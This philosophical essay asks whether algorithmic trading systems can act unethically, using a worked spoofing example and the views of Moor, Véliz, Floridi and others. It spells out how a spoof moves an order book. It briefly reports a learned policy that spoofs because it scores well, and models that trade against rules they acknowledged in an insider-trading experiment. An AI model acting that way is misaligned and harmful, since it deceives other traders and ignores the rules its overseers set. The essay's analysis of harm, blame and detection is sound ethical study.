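# Can a Trading System Act Unethically? Optimisers, Rules and Responsibility for Market Harm

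## Trading systems, market harm and what "unethical" could mean

A trading system is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell on a financial market and sends the orders itself, without a person approving each one. Banks, hedge funds, market-making firms and, lately, hobbyists run such programs. Most of this trading raises no objection, but sometimes a system's orders distort prices or mislead other traders, and its owner gains by it. This is called market manipulation. People readily call a human manipulator unethical, but it is much less clear what the word could mean for a program, which has no moral concern of its own and pursues whatever goal its builders gave it. The word is also hard to apply because it covers several different accusations.

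### The order book, and a spoof worth eight dollars

An exchange keeps an order book for each share it lists, showing the price and size of every unfilled order to buy or sell. An order to buy is called a bid, and an order to sell is called an offer (some traders say "ask"). Someone who wants to trade at once buys at the lowest offer or sells at the highest bid. Other orders wait in a queue. The exchange fills those with the best price first and, on most exchanges, fills orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived. The midpoint between the best bid and the best offer is a rough gauge of what the share is worth at that moment.

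A trader can cancel an order any time before someone trades with it. Most cancellations are innocent. A firm that earns money by quoting both a bid and an offer has to cancel and repost its quotes whenever the market moves, or faster traders will trade against its out-of-date prices.

Traders also watch the book for hints about where the price is going. They can see the size of the waiting orders but usually not who sent them or why. If bids far outnumber offers, demand seems strong and the price will probably rise. Spoofing exploits that inference. The spoofer places orders intending to cancel them before they trade, usually to give a false picture of supply or demand.

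Suppose the best bid for a share is $100.00 and the best offer $100.02, so that the midpoint is $100.01. A trading system buys 100 shares at 100.02. It then places bids for 5,000 shares one cent behind the best bid. With made-up sizes for everyone else's orders, the book changes like this:

| Side | Price | Shares at the start | Shares after the system's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 100.03 | 500 | 500 |
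| Offer | 100.02 | 300 | 200 |
| Bid | 100.00 | 300 | 300 |
| Bid | 99.99 | 400 | 5,400 |

Bids and offers were roughly balanced at the start, but bids now outnumber offers by about eight to one, and other traders mistake this for real demand. Some buy the remaining cheap offers, some sellers withdraw theirs to ask for more, and bidders raise their prices to avoid missing the rise. The system raises its own bids too, keeping them a cent below the others so that a seller would reach them only after filling all the better bids. When the best bid reaches 100.10, the system sells its 100 shares to those bidders and cancels its own bids for 5,000.

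The system paid $10,002 and received $10,010, a gain of $8 before fees. The buyers paid 9 cents a share above the earlier midpoint, or $9 in all. The other dollar went to whoever sold the system its shares at 100.02, a cent above the midpoint. These sums are tiny, but a program can repeat the sequence thousands of times a day. If someone had sold into the large bids, the system would have had to pay about half a million dollars for the shares. It took that risk for a gain of $8, so it is unlikely that the bids were placed to acquire shares.

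### Three kinds of trading system

The orders in this example could come from programs that work in quite different ways.

The oldest kind of trading system follows fixed rules. A programmer writes instructions such as "if bids outnumber offers three to one, buy 100 shares", and the program carries them out. If such a program spoofs, somebody wrote either rules that amount to spoofing or several harmless-looking rules that combine into it.

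A second kind of trading system learns its behaviour through reinforcement learning. Training produces a policy, which maps what the system observes (the order book, its own holdings, the time left in the day) to the order it sends. The developers let the policy trade in a simulator or a live market, score each step, usually by profit, and adjust the policy to make orders that led to higher scores more likely. If other traders in that market react to the order book, placing large bids, then selling and cancelling the bids may score well. Training will then strengthen this pattern, even if no developer wrote it into the code.

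The newest kind of trading system is an agent built on a language model, a network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Surrounding software feeds the model prices, news and instructions in ordinary English, and turns its replies into orders. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* (April 2026) describes one built by a hydrologist who had never traded. Its language model uses news and social media to estimate how probable an event is, and decides when the market price is wrong. Even this system is a hybrid of a model and a fixed rule, because the size of each bet is set by the Kelly criterion, a formula based on the odds and the estimated chance of winning.

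An optimiser is a system that selects whatever actions score highest on a given measure. The measure is its objective, which in trading is usually profit adjusted for risk and cost:

objective = expected profit − λ × risk − trading costs

The builders choose λ, which sets how much profit the system will give up to avoid a unit of risk. A constraint is a limit the optimiser may not cross, however much crossing it would earn, such as "never hold more than 1,000 shares". The buyers' $9 loss enters the formula only as revenue, through the higher price at which the system sells, and not as a cost. Unless a constraint rules the sequence out, this objective favours it by $8.

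The label "optimiser" fits the three kinds of system unequally. With fixed rules, a person did most of the optimising beforehand by testing variants and keeping the most profitable. A learned policy was optimised during training and may now simply repeat what training reinforced. A language-model agent may never have been trained on trading profit. It receives its objective as a sentence, and how single-mindedly it pursues that objective is an empirical question.

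### Which of them trade now

Programs of the first kind are widespread. According to the CNA commentary, algorithms carry out an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of spot currency trading. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* (August 2026) reports that they accounted for half the turnover in shares on India's National Stock Exchange in the 2025 financial year, up from 17 per cent in 2011. The article reads like promotion, but it cites exchange data. Both figures include every order an algorithm sends, however simple the algorithm.

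Learning systems are harder to count. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published survey results in March 2025. Of 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies, 63 per cent named algorithmic trading as a use of AI that they saw in their markets or expected soon. Of 184 industry respondents, only 7.6 per cent reported using AI, or expecting to, for algorithmic trading, high-frequency trading or market making. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a regulator could report a use found at a single firm, while each industry respondent answered for one organisation, and some were exchanges. Neither figure isolates reinforcement learning, because IOSCO counted everything from simple regressions to language models as AI. IOSCO cites the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, on the use of reinforcement learning for trade execution,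 which involves placing an order in the market at a good price. It also notes that complex models take time to compute, which makes them unsuitable where speed decides who profits.

Traders are sceptical of language-model agents. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in November that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, because agents might go rogue and because human relationships still matter in the business. Traders have an interest in believing this, but central bankers, who don't share that interest, describe current use similarly. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a forum in Portugal in June 2026 that trading firms so far give autonomous AI mainly operational jobs with less at stake, and that this might soon change, according to the account that Euronext carried. She also thought the financial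 system would probably evolve towards AI agents "devising and executing trading strategies", in a passage that the law firm Burges Salmon quotes. In April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found that firms were not yet using agentic tools in ways that posed systemic risk, as Bruce (2026) reported for Reuters. That finding concerns risk to the whole system, so firms could still be using these tools a fair amount.

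The Euronext account also mentions a larger figure, from a survey in which 52 per cent of finance firms already use agentic AI. That figure covers finance firms in general and any use of agents, and Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that claims of adoption should be treated with caution while the term has no clear definition. Morgan reports in *Tale of two halves* that Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, has said that agents there do in hours or days what staff with PhDs do in weeks or months. Griffin's claim is about skilled work inside the firm, and an agent can do much of that work without placing an order.

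The hydrologist argues that supervisors are watching the wrong traders, because they survey regulated firms while individuals build agents at home and report to nobody. He or she cites estimates that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events, are bots, and that AI agents operate over 30 per cent of its wallets. These figures are second-hand, and a prediction market is very different from a stock exchange. Still, it is plausible that agents that trade on their own remain unusual at large firms and may already be common in at least one market that is cheap to enter.

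### Harm, wrong, blame and who answers

The trader in the example could instead be a pension fund that really wants several thousand shares. The fund buys 100, bids for 5,000 more, and keeps raising its bids as the price rises. At 100.10 it decides that the share is too expensive, sells the shares it has bought and cancels its remaining bids. The other traders lose the same $9. Someone who saw only the orders could not tell the fund from the spoofer.

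So harm and wrong are different things. Harm is the loss itself, which is identical in both cases. A wrong act breaches a moral requirement, and hardly anyone would say that the fund committed one. What makes the spoof wrong is disputed, though most answers appeal to intent or deception. A spoof that fools nobody harms nobody, but many people would still call it wrong.

A further question is whether anyone is morally responsible, meaning that others can fairly blame or praise them for what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have been causally connected to the outcome, usually with some control over it. They must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences of their actions. They must also have been free to act otherwise. A junior employee who switches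 on a vendor's software each morning, with no idea that it spoofs, meets at most the first condition.

Accountability is looser, since someone can be required to explain, repair or bear sanctions for an outcome without being to blame for it. The junior's firm may owe the buyers an explanation and their $9 even if everyone there acted in good faith. Legal liability is narrower again, because it covers only what a court or regulator can impose under the rules in force. A firm can be liable when it did nothing blameworthy, and a person who did act wrongly can escape liability. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, saw a practical problem with treating liability as all that matters. Once someone has been found to pay, nobody else has to answer for the outcome, whereas accountability extends to everyone who had a part in it.

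"The algorithm behaved unethically" can therefore express at least three separate complaints: that the conduct was wrong, that the system is to blame for it, or that someone else is to blame. One person might think the spoof was wrong and blame the developer but not the system. Another might think it was wrong but that neither the system nor anyone else is to blame. Philosophers call this second case a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems called for although nobody meets the conditions for it.

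### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Whether the system itself could be to blame depends on what kind of thing it is. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, classified machines by their connection with ethics in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), and restated the classification for a general audience in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Writers on the subject still use it. "Ethical" here describes the kind of connection a machine has with ethics, so a machine of any of the lower kinds can be good or bad.

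An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out, has ethical considerations built into its design. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor says it acts from ethics, not merely according to it. Full ethical agents do this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are his main example.

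Every trading system is an ethical-impact agent, since its trades leave other people richer or poorer. One that runs on fixed rules and checks each order against a limit, to protect the market from the system's errors, is also an implicit ethical agent. If a programmer wrote the spoofing sequence into a system, that system is what Moor called an implicit unethical agent. His example was a computer with a "built in vice" because a virus has set it to send spam.

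Learned policies are harder to classify. Moor tied the built-in virtues of implicit agents to specific programming or hardware and contrasted them with habits. A policy that learned to spoof because spoofing scored well has something much closer to a habit, which no one designed. It is still probably best classed as an implicit unethical agent, though its vice came from the objective and the training market. Such a policy contains no representation of an ethical principle unless its developers put one there, so it is not an explicit agent.

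With language-model agents, the answer depends on how strictly the definition is read. Such an agent can give a competent, reasoned answer when asked whether spoofing is wrong. Moor thought that asking a machine to justify its decisions would be the best test of its ethical competence, and in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) he allowed that an explicit agent need only "act as if it had" general principles. He added that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. On this looser reading, a language-model agent can qualify as explicit. On the stricter reading, it must act from ethics, which means that the principles it states must have some influence on the orders it places. A fluent justification does not show that they do. Few philosophers would call any present machine a full ethical agent.

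Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all. If so, "the system spoofed the market" is shorthand, like "the storm took the roof off".

There are four competing views of a system like the one in the example. Some people hold that only a being with moral understanding can do wrong, so the program caused harm but did no wrong. Others reply that a system without a mind can still do wrong, because we can judge what it did to the market without assuming it has a mind. A third group places the wrong with the people and firms who chose the objective, built the system and let it trade. A fourth would set moral agency aside and ask whether the orders broke the law and who is legally responsible.

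## The view that only a being with moral understanding can do wrong

On the first of these views, a being can do wrong only if it can understand why an act is wrong and hold back for that reason. The program in the spoofing example can do neither. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) defends this view for algorithms in general. Bernáth writes on whether machines without consciousness can be morally responsible, and his examples include sophisticated automated trading systems, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

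### Véliz's argument

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a conscious person and behaves in the same way, but experiences nothing. Véliz imagines a moral version. It gives to charity, insults people and betrays them, and never feels empathy, remorse or guilt. Such a creature could do a great deal of good or harm, but so can a hurricane. What Véliz wants to know is whether it could be a moral agent, a being whose acts we can judge right or wrong as its own. She thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in a few areas, such as choosing between job applicants. Her argument that they are not moral agents has five steps:

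1. A moral agent is morally responsible for what it does.
2. To be responsible, it must respond to moral reasons as reasons, which means recognising other people's claims and letting them guide what it does.
3. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
4. Nothing can matter to a being that cannot feel, at a minimum, pleasure and pain.
5. Algorithms feel nothing.

Some philosophers, including Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, think that something can be a moral agent without being open to blame. Véliz replies that morality is about evaluating conduct, so it makes no sense to call something a moral agent but not hold it responsible.

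She reaches the second and third steps by asking what kind of autonomy morality requires. Engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without help, but by that definition a tornado is autonomous. Véliz considers eight senses of the word that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished and keeps two, governing oneself and responding to reasons. A robot might offer to carry the shopping of anyone who is struggling with a bag, but she says the struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason. Similarly, a human trader can treat the buyers' $9 loss as a reason not to spoof, whereas the system's objective includes it only as revenue. A developer could stop the spoofing by adding a term that subtracts the loss, which would turn the $8 gain into a $1 loss, but that would be reprogramming the system rather than persuading it.

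The fourth step comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally without some feeling. According to Véliz, people imagine what an act would do to others, and they flinch or take pleasure in the thought because they know what pain and pleasure are like. They don't need to have felt the same pain, so someone who has never given birth can still want to help a woman in labour. A being that has never felt anything has no such experience to draw on, and its "values" are at most a list of items with numerical weights. The λ in a trading objective, which sets how heavily risk counts, is one such weight.

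Véliz admits that she cannot prove the fifth step, but she points out that she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel, and suspects that feeling may require a biological body. In *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's paper, Barrow (2022) finds the comparison unsatisfying, because algorithms affect people's lives in ways that rocks do not, and nobody can check from outside whether something feels. Those effects make a mistake more serious but not more likely, since a thing's effects on people are no evidence that it has feelings.

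Véliz claims that Moor was wrong to separate explicit ethical agents from full ones, which are also conscious, because nothing can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without feeling. If the argument succeeds, a language-model agent that reasons fluently about spoofing is no closer to moral agency than a cash machine.

### Following a rule and conforming to it

The second step draws on an older distinction between doing what a rule requires and following the rule. In his *Groundwork* of 1785, Immanuel Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because honest dealing is in his own interest. The shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and Kant thought such honesty had no moral worth.

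Suppose developers try to ensure that a trading system never spoofs by deleting "cancel" from its available actions, so that each order stays in the book until it trades or the market closes. A bid for 5,000 shares is now a real offer to spend half a million dollars. The safeguard works, but it is expensive because the system can no longer withdraw out-of-date quotes either. Despite its spotless record, the system falls short even of the shopkeeper, because he could cheat and has a motive not to, while the system has no other option. He is more like a policy that can still cancel orders but has learned in training that spoofing costs more in fines than it earns. If the developers cut the fine to a dollar and retrained that policy, it would probably spoof.

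Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a similar distinction with a different argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who learns to count in twos and does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many different rules, so behaviour alone can't show which rule someone is following. For Wittgenstein, following a rule means taking part in a practice in which people learn the rule, make mistakes and correct one another. The orders of the system without a cancel action fit "do not deceive other traders" and "never withdraw an offer" equally well, and nothing in the system gives us more reason to choose the first. The system can't apply the rule against spoofing correctly because it can't misapply it.

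The same reasoning covers systems that do spoof. If a system never followed the rule, its spoofing departs from what the rule requires much as a slow clock departs from the right time. The system's owner should fix it and may have to compensate people, but on this view the system has not disobeyed anyone.

But neither Kant nor Wittgenstein explains the distinction by feeling. Kant denied moral worth even to people who help others because they enjoy spreading happiness, and Wittgenstein argued that thinking you are following a rule doesn't mean that you are. So Véliz depends on Hume for the step that excludes machines. Matravers observes in *Holding Psychopaths Responsible* that moral philosophers disagree about which capacities responsibility requires. Kantians look for a certain kind of practical reasoning, Humeans for sympathy, and Aristotelians for both. A machine that felt nothing but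 reasoned well about what it ought to do would fail Véliz's test, though it might pass a Kantian one. Fixed-rule systems and policies learned from profit fail both tests, because they do not reason about what they ought to do.

### Would we blame a psychopath?

The nearest human case is the psychopath. Real psychopaths vary, so philosophers usually discuss an idealised one, who is generally rational but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to hurt them. He knows the rules but doesn't grasp their moral force. If he can still be blameworthy, moral understanding may not be necessary for wrongdoing.

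Neil Levy would largely excuse a psychopath who harms someone. In a 2007 argument that Matravers quotes, Levy says that psychopaths think hurting people is wrong only because it is against the rules. Breaking a mere rule usually deserves much less blame than committing a moral wrong, so Levy concludes that a psychopath deserves less blame than an ordinary person who does the same harm.

The evidence for the first premise came from a test that psychologists devised for children. Even three-year-olds say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would be wrong whatever the teacher said. The psychologist James Blair found that a small group of imprisoned psychopaths could not reliably make this distinction. They said that breaking ordinary rules would be wrong even if an authority allowed it, and Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed.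 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later removed that incentive by telling participants that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, and psychopaths then did as well as the other participants.

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, answers that Aharoni's team had changed the question by asking participants to predict what most people would think. An anthropologist who knows how a community uses moral language can do that even if she rejects its morality.

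Levy also gives an argument that does not depend on this evidence. How much we blame someone should reflect the moral content of their act, which depends on what they intended and which considerations they were aware of. An act has more moral content when the person ignores a moral reason they recognise than when they never register it. Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who fails to help hunt down an escaped slave. The psychopath has broken what his neighbours take to be a moral rule, but he deserves no blame for it. Breaking a genuine moral rule seems no different to him, so Levy thinks his ignorance also excuses him in that case. Levy concedes that some psychopaths may grasp parts of morality that do not depend on harm, and so may deserve some blame.

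This matters for markets because the rule against spoofing seems to be partly a convention. Levy notes that breaking a convention such as queueing can be morally wrong because it disrupts the plans of people who relied on it. Traders likewise rely on most orders in the book being genuine. Someone who can't see why harm to others matters won't see why this reliance matters either.

Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, argues against this view. He describes two people who knowingly injure you to get what they want, without asking whether the injury is justified. One could have understood the moral objection but didn't think of it. The other is a psychopath, who could not have understood it. Both were aware of the same consequences and acted for the same reasons, so Talbert doesn't see why you should resent only the first. The psychopath has judged that your welfare gives him no reason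 to refrain, and Talbert thinks this disregard is enough for blame, even though the psychopath cannot put the judgement in moral terms. Talbert adds that if resentment proper applies only to people capable of moral understanding, some closely related emotion would still be appropriate.

Dana Nelkin challenges Talbert's argument, which might seem to cover the spoofing system as well because the system's objective gives no weight to the buyers' loss. She uses Psychlops, a creature invented by Gary Watson that resembles an optimiser much more closely than psychopaths do. Psychlops can make only judgements such as "this tastes good, so that counts in favour of eating it". If it kills someone, its act implies that the death does not matter, but Watson calls it ferocious, not malicious. Nelkin says that Psychlops fails to respect its victims, which is not the same as disrespecting them, and she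 doubts that psychopaths can show any more ill will than it can.

Talbert replies that psychopaths are far more like us. They weigh many kinds of reasons, live among other people as colleagues and relatives, can reflect on the pain they cause and endorse it, and can oppose someone's interests because they are that person's interests. A learned trading policy does none of this. It responds only to what affected its score in training. It never reflects on its objective and approves of it, and it cannot set itself against the buyers because it observes only prices and order sizes. The policy is therefore more like Psychlops than like a psychopath, and even Talbert's reasoning gives no ground for blaming it. On Levy's account, blame is even harder to justify, since the policy's orders have about as little moral content as an act can have.

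A language-model agent is harder to classify. It can read the news, discuss the interests of pensioners and compare considerations unrelated to its profit. These abilities make up much of the breadth that separates the psychopath from Psychlops. Defenders and critics of such agents disagree about whether they can also endorse anything.

Véliz uses psychopaths to argue against the suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent algorithm would become a moral agent, since psychopaths can be very intelligent and still fail to appreciate morality. An obvious objection is that psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain. She replies that feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and cites research in which the psychopaths who tolerated pain best also tended to be the most callous. The finding is consistent with her view, but it compares people who all feel something, so it cannot show what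 a being that feels nothing could understand.

### Understanding without feeling

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that moral agency requires four capacities: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. She argues that a being with no experiences could have all four.

Semler's argument about action starts from an ordinary desire. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. According to Semler, she need not feel anything in particular to want it, because a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Semler says the same of Thea's wider aim, to share what she knows. If this account is right, a machine could have desires, and perhaps things could matter to it. A defender of Véliz could answer that Thea enjoys some things and suffers from others, and that she cares about teaching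 partly for that reason. Even if some of her desires come without feeling, it doesn't follow that a being without any feelings could have desires. Véliz herself dismisses talk of an algorithm's "drives" as a manner of speaking, because she thinks an agent can change course for a reason only if it can feel the reason's pull. Semler denies this, so the reply will persuade only people who already agree with Hume.

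Semler's conclusion is about what someone could build in principle, and she does not claim that existing AI systems possess moral concepts. She thinks possessing them plausibly requires at least being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones and to apply each concept as sophisticatedly as people do. A policy trained on order-book data has neither ability. One can therefore agree with Semler about consciousness and with Véliz about most trading systems now in use.

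Véliz anticipated a broader version of the objection, that being a moral agent is just a matter of acting like one. She has two replies. One is that nobody can reduce morality to instructions, because instructions capture only a proxy for it. A robot ordered never to make anyone cry would refuse to vaccinate a child. A market example would be a rule against cancelling more than 90 per cent of one's orders, which would catch honest market makers and miss a patient spoofer. The reply works well for systems with hand-written rules but less well for language models, which nobody programmed with a list of moral instructions, although the scores used to train them are proxies too.

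Véliz considers the other reply more important. If we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who designed, commissioned and supervised them will escape blame, and others will build such systems more recklessly. Punishing the algorithm would achieve nothing, since it has no freedom or comfort that it values. These are good reasons to be careful about how a firm describes a spoof by its software, but they are not evidence about whether the software is a moral agent. Blaming the algorithm also need not reduce the blame on people, since two people who plan a fraud together can both be fully to blame for it. Véliz could fairly reply that she treats moral agency as a practical question from the start, and cares about it because someone has to answer for the harm.

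Semler shares some of this caution. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, she supposes that developers have built artificial moral agents that are not conscious, and argues that we would still have reason to reserve certain decisions for people. Such machines would have a different moral status from ours and no emotions about what they decide.

### Language models that can explain what is wrong with a spoof

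A language-model agent that can say a spoof is wrong because it misleads other traders into paying too much has given the right moral reason, or something close to it. Being able to state that reason does not necessarily mean the agent understands it.

Language models are good at producing such reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) revisited 1,000 moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written rubrics listing the considerations a good analysis should cover. In earlier work, models gave open-ended answers to the dilemmas and scored poorly against the rubrics. When the researchers instead asked leading models to write rubrics themselves, the models included 83 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' considerations. The researchers conclude that reports of poor moral reasoning are overstated, but they leave open how such performance relates to genuine competence.

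*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which readers rated models' moral justifications as highly as those of professional ethicists, or higher. It also reviews work that found moral categories in the models' internal activity, so the competence is not just a matter of wording. Yet in some of the same literature, models endorsed a principle in the abstract and then judged concrete cases differently, or changed their justifications depending on who seemed to be asking. In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and other researchers call the underlying difficulty the "facsimile problem": a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. According to UAB, a co-author's university, they conclude that current tests cannot establish moral competence. One reason may be what the tests measure. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69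 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most checked whether a model's judgements matched people's on carefully chosen scenarios.

Véliz wrote before chatbots became common, but her remarks on psychopaths suggest she would not treat a chatbot's skill at discussing morality as evidence of moral understanding. Psychopaths can discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is right without any conviction of their own. Levy's anthropologist is a closer comparison, because a language model learned from a vast record of how people use moral language, and Levy distinguishes skill in using that language from moral belief.

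Philosophers have also used arguments that don't involve feelings to distinguish explaining a moral reason from understanding it. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price. He can explain that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the people who need the drug, but he doesn't see why that should affect what he does, and he goes ahead. Dishaw argues that the manager fails to understand how the wrongness of an act bears on the decision whether to do it. Unlike a weak-willed manager, who would conclude that he ought not to raise the price but do so anyway, he never reaches that conclusion.

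A language-model agent that explained the objection to spoofing and then placed the bids would be in one of these two positions, if it understood anything at all. Models sometimes trade against rules they have acknowledged, as an experiment with insider trading showed. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, a short piece in a student journal, applies a related standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Anyone who gives a reason takes on a commitment, and must stand by it or withdraw it when something conflicts with it. A trader who says "that would mislead people" has given colleagues grounds to object if she does it an hour later. An agent's explanation carries such a commitment only if it constrains the orders that follow.

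Even an agent that explained the objection and never spoofed could be only conforming to a rule, because its training may have shaped what it says and which orders it places for unrelated reasons. A better test would keep the profit and the wording of the rules fixed and change only who, if anyone, gets hurt. Researchers could tell the agent that every other account belongs to the exchange's own test software, so nobody would lose money, and see whether its orders changed. They could also offer it a profitable trade that no rule forbids but that would deceive a pension fund. If the agent's orders depended on the harm in both cases, and in others unlike anything in its training, it would be hard to deny that it responds in some sense to the moral reason. That could count as understanding on Semler's account, but Véliz would still want to know whether the pension fund's loss mattered to the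 agent.

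## The view that a system without a mind can still do wrong

In the second view, an agent is judged by the good or evil it causes, regardless of its feelings, intentions or free will. Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* and called it "mind-less morality". If they are right, a trading system can be a moral agent, and even an evil one, although it would be silly to blame it.

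### What counts as an agent

Floridi and Sanders gave three conditions for being an agent:

1. Interactivity: the agent and its surroundings act on each other.
2. Autonomy: the agent can change its own state without anything outside prompting the change.
3. Adaptability: the agent's experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether something meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer can see. Floridi and Sanders call a chosen set of observable features a level of abstraction. In *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature*, a chapter based on the earlier paper, Floridi (2021) illustrates the idea with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Menace has a box for each of about 300 positions, filled with coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the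 box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads that were picked. After a draw or a win, the operator adds more beads of the same colours, which makes those moves more likely next time. Through this very simple form of reinforcement learning, Menace eventually stops losing.

Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent but never sees it learn, so at that level it is not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it meets all three conditions. But someone who can also see the beads and the operator's manual will notice that the same rules govern every game and only the contents of the boxes change, so at this level Menace again fails the third condition.

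This seems to make agency depend on the observer. Floridi replies that some levels serve a given purpose better than others, and that the outside view suits most modern software because its users cannot read the code. The most detailed level is not obviously right for people either. If scientists could write down the fixed procedure by which a brain changes, humans would also fail the third condition at that level, but few people would conclude that humans are not agents.

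A spoofing system with fixed rules is interactive, since the order book affects its orders and its orders affect the book. It is also autonomous if, for example, an internal timer triggers its cancellations. But it is not adaptable, because trading never changes the code its programmer wrote. Someone who couldn't read that code could easily mistake a rule that sets the size of each order by last week's price swings for learning. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* criticises Floridi and Sanders on this point by separating the user's view from the designer's. The designer can see that a program running on a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and so the designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

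A learned policy is adaptable while it is learning. If the developers freeze it before letting it trade, it stops changing with experience and fails the third condition, as the fixed rules do. If they retrain it every night, an observer will see an agent after watching for a month but not after an afternoon. This dependence on how long someone watches is awkward for a theory of wrongdoing. The most sensible repair is probably to treat the policy and its training procedure as a single agent, since together they produced the spoofing.

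### Setting a threshold for spoofing

Floridi counts an action as moral or immoral if it can cause good or evil, and he counts anything capable of such actions as a moral agent. He asks readers to imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both respond to a patient, make their own decisions and revise their methods based on what has worked before. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine. If we can't tell from the footage which is which, Floridi thinks we should accept that both are moral agents.

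Someone who shares Véliz's view will object that the camera leaves out what matters. Floridi answers that nobody can observe another agent's intentions directly, and that intentions become relevant only later, when we ask whether the agent is responsible. This defends the order of his questions, but it doesn't show that the answer to the first should be called "moral".

To apply the test, people choose a quantity that they can compute from the observable features and set a limit for it. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the limit, and evil if any of them exceeds it. Floridi admits that people have to use ethical judgement to set the limit.

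For spoofing, a natural quantity is the gap between the demand a trader displays and the demand that is real:

gap = (shares bid for − shares offered) − shares the trader would buy and keep

Subtracting the offers protects honest market makers. A firm that quotes 300 shares on each side shows no net demand and wants to keep no shares, so its gap is zero. We can ignore the gap's sign to catch false offers as well as false bids. Suppose the limit is 500 shares.

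The last term is the difficult one. An exchange that has only the record of orders could use the number of shares the trader actually bought through the displayed orders. Someone with access to the software can do better by replaying the day in a simulator, adding an imaginary seller who fills the bids, and counting how many of those shares the system still holds at the close. Here are the results for the spoofing system, for the pension fund that placed the same orders because it wanted the shares, and for the market maker:

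| Trader | Net demand shown | Gap from the order record | Gap from the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing system | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Pension fund | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Market maker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by the order record alone, an investigator would find both the pension fund and the spoofer at fault. The replay shows that the fund did no wrong, because the fund would have kept the shares. (If people rather than software make the fund's decisions, an investigator would have to rely on its documents instead.) So the test can separate the two cases without any claim about what a system feels or intends, but only at a level of abstraction that includes how the system would behave in other circumstances, which other traders can't observe.

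A fixed-rule spoofer and a learned one that send the same orders get the same score. To someone who can read the code, however, the fixed-rule system is not an agent, so the evil comes from whoever wrote the rules. The learned policy, taken together with its training, is an agent, and it is an evil one because its gap exceeds the limit. This fits the facts fairly well, since nobody chose the learned system's spoofing, though it may seem odd that a system that taught itself to spoof does wrong while one built to spoof does not. Developers could also run the replay after each round of training to find the round in which the gap first passed 500.

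By this definition, a single violation makes an agent evil, which seems harsh on a system that malfunctions once because of a bug. The choice of what to measure can make the definition less strict. For an email filter, Floridi suggests limiting the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly, so that one mistake doesn't by itself make the filter evil.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi thinks it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app. To avoid implying that we should, he separates accountability from responsibility. He uses "accountable" in a weaker sense than usual: an agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome is good or evil. It doesn't have to explain anything or pay anyone. To be responsible, it must also have had the right mental states.

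Floridi's examples are Oedipus, small children and rescue dogs. Oedipus tried to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but did both. Floridi says Oedipus was the source of these evils but not responsible for them. Parents correct children who are too young to blame. A search dog that saves a life is only playing a game, but Floridi considers it a moral agent that has done good. He calls it a "juridical fallacy" to assume that all moral assessment comes down to finding someone responsible.

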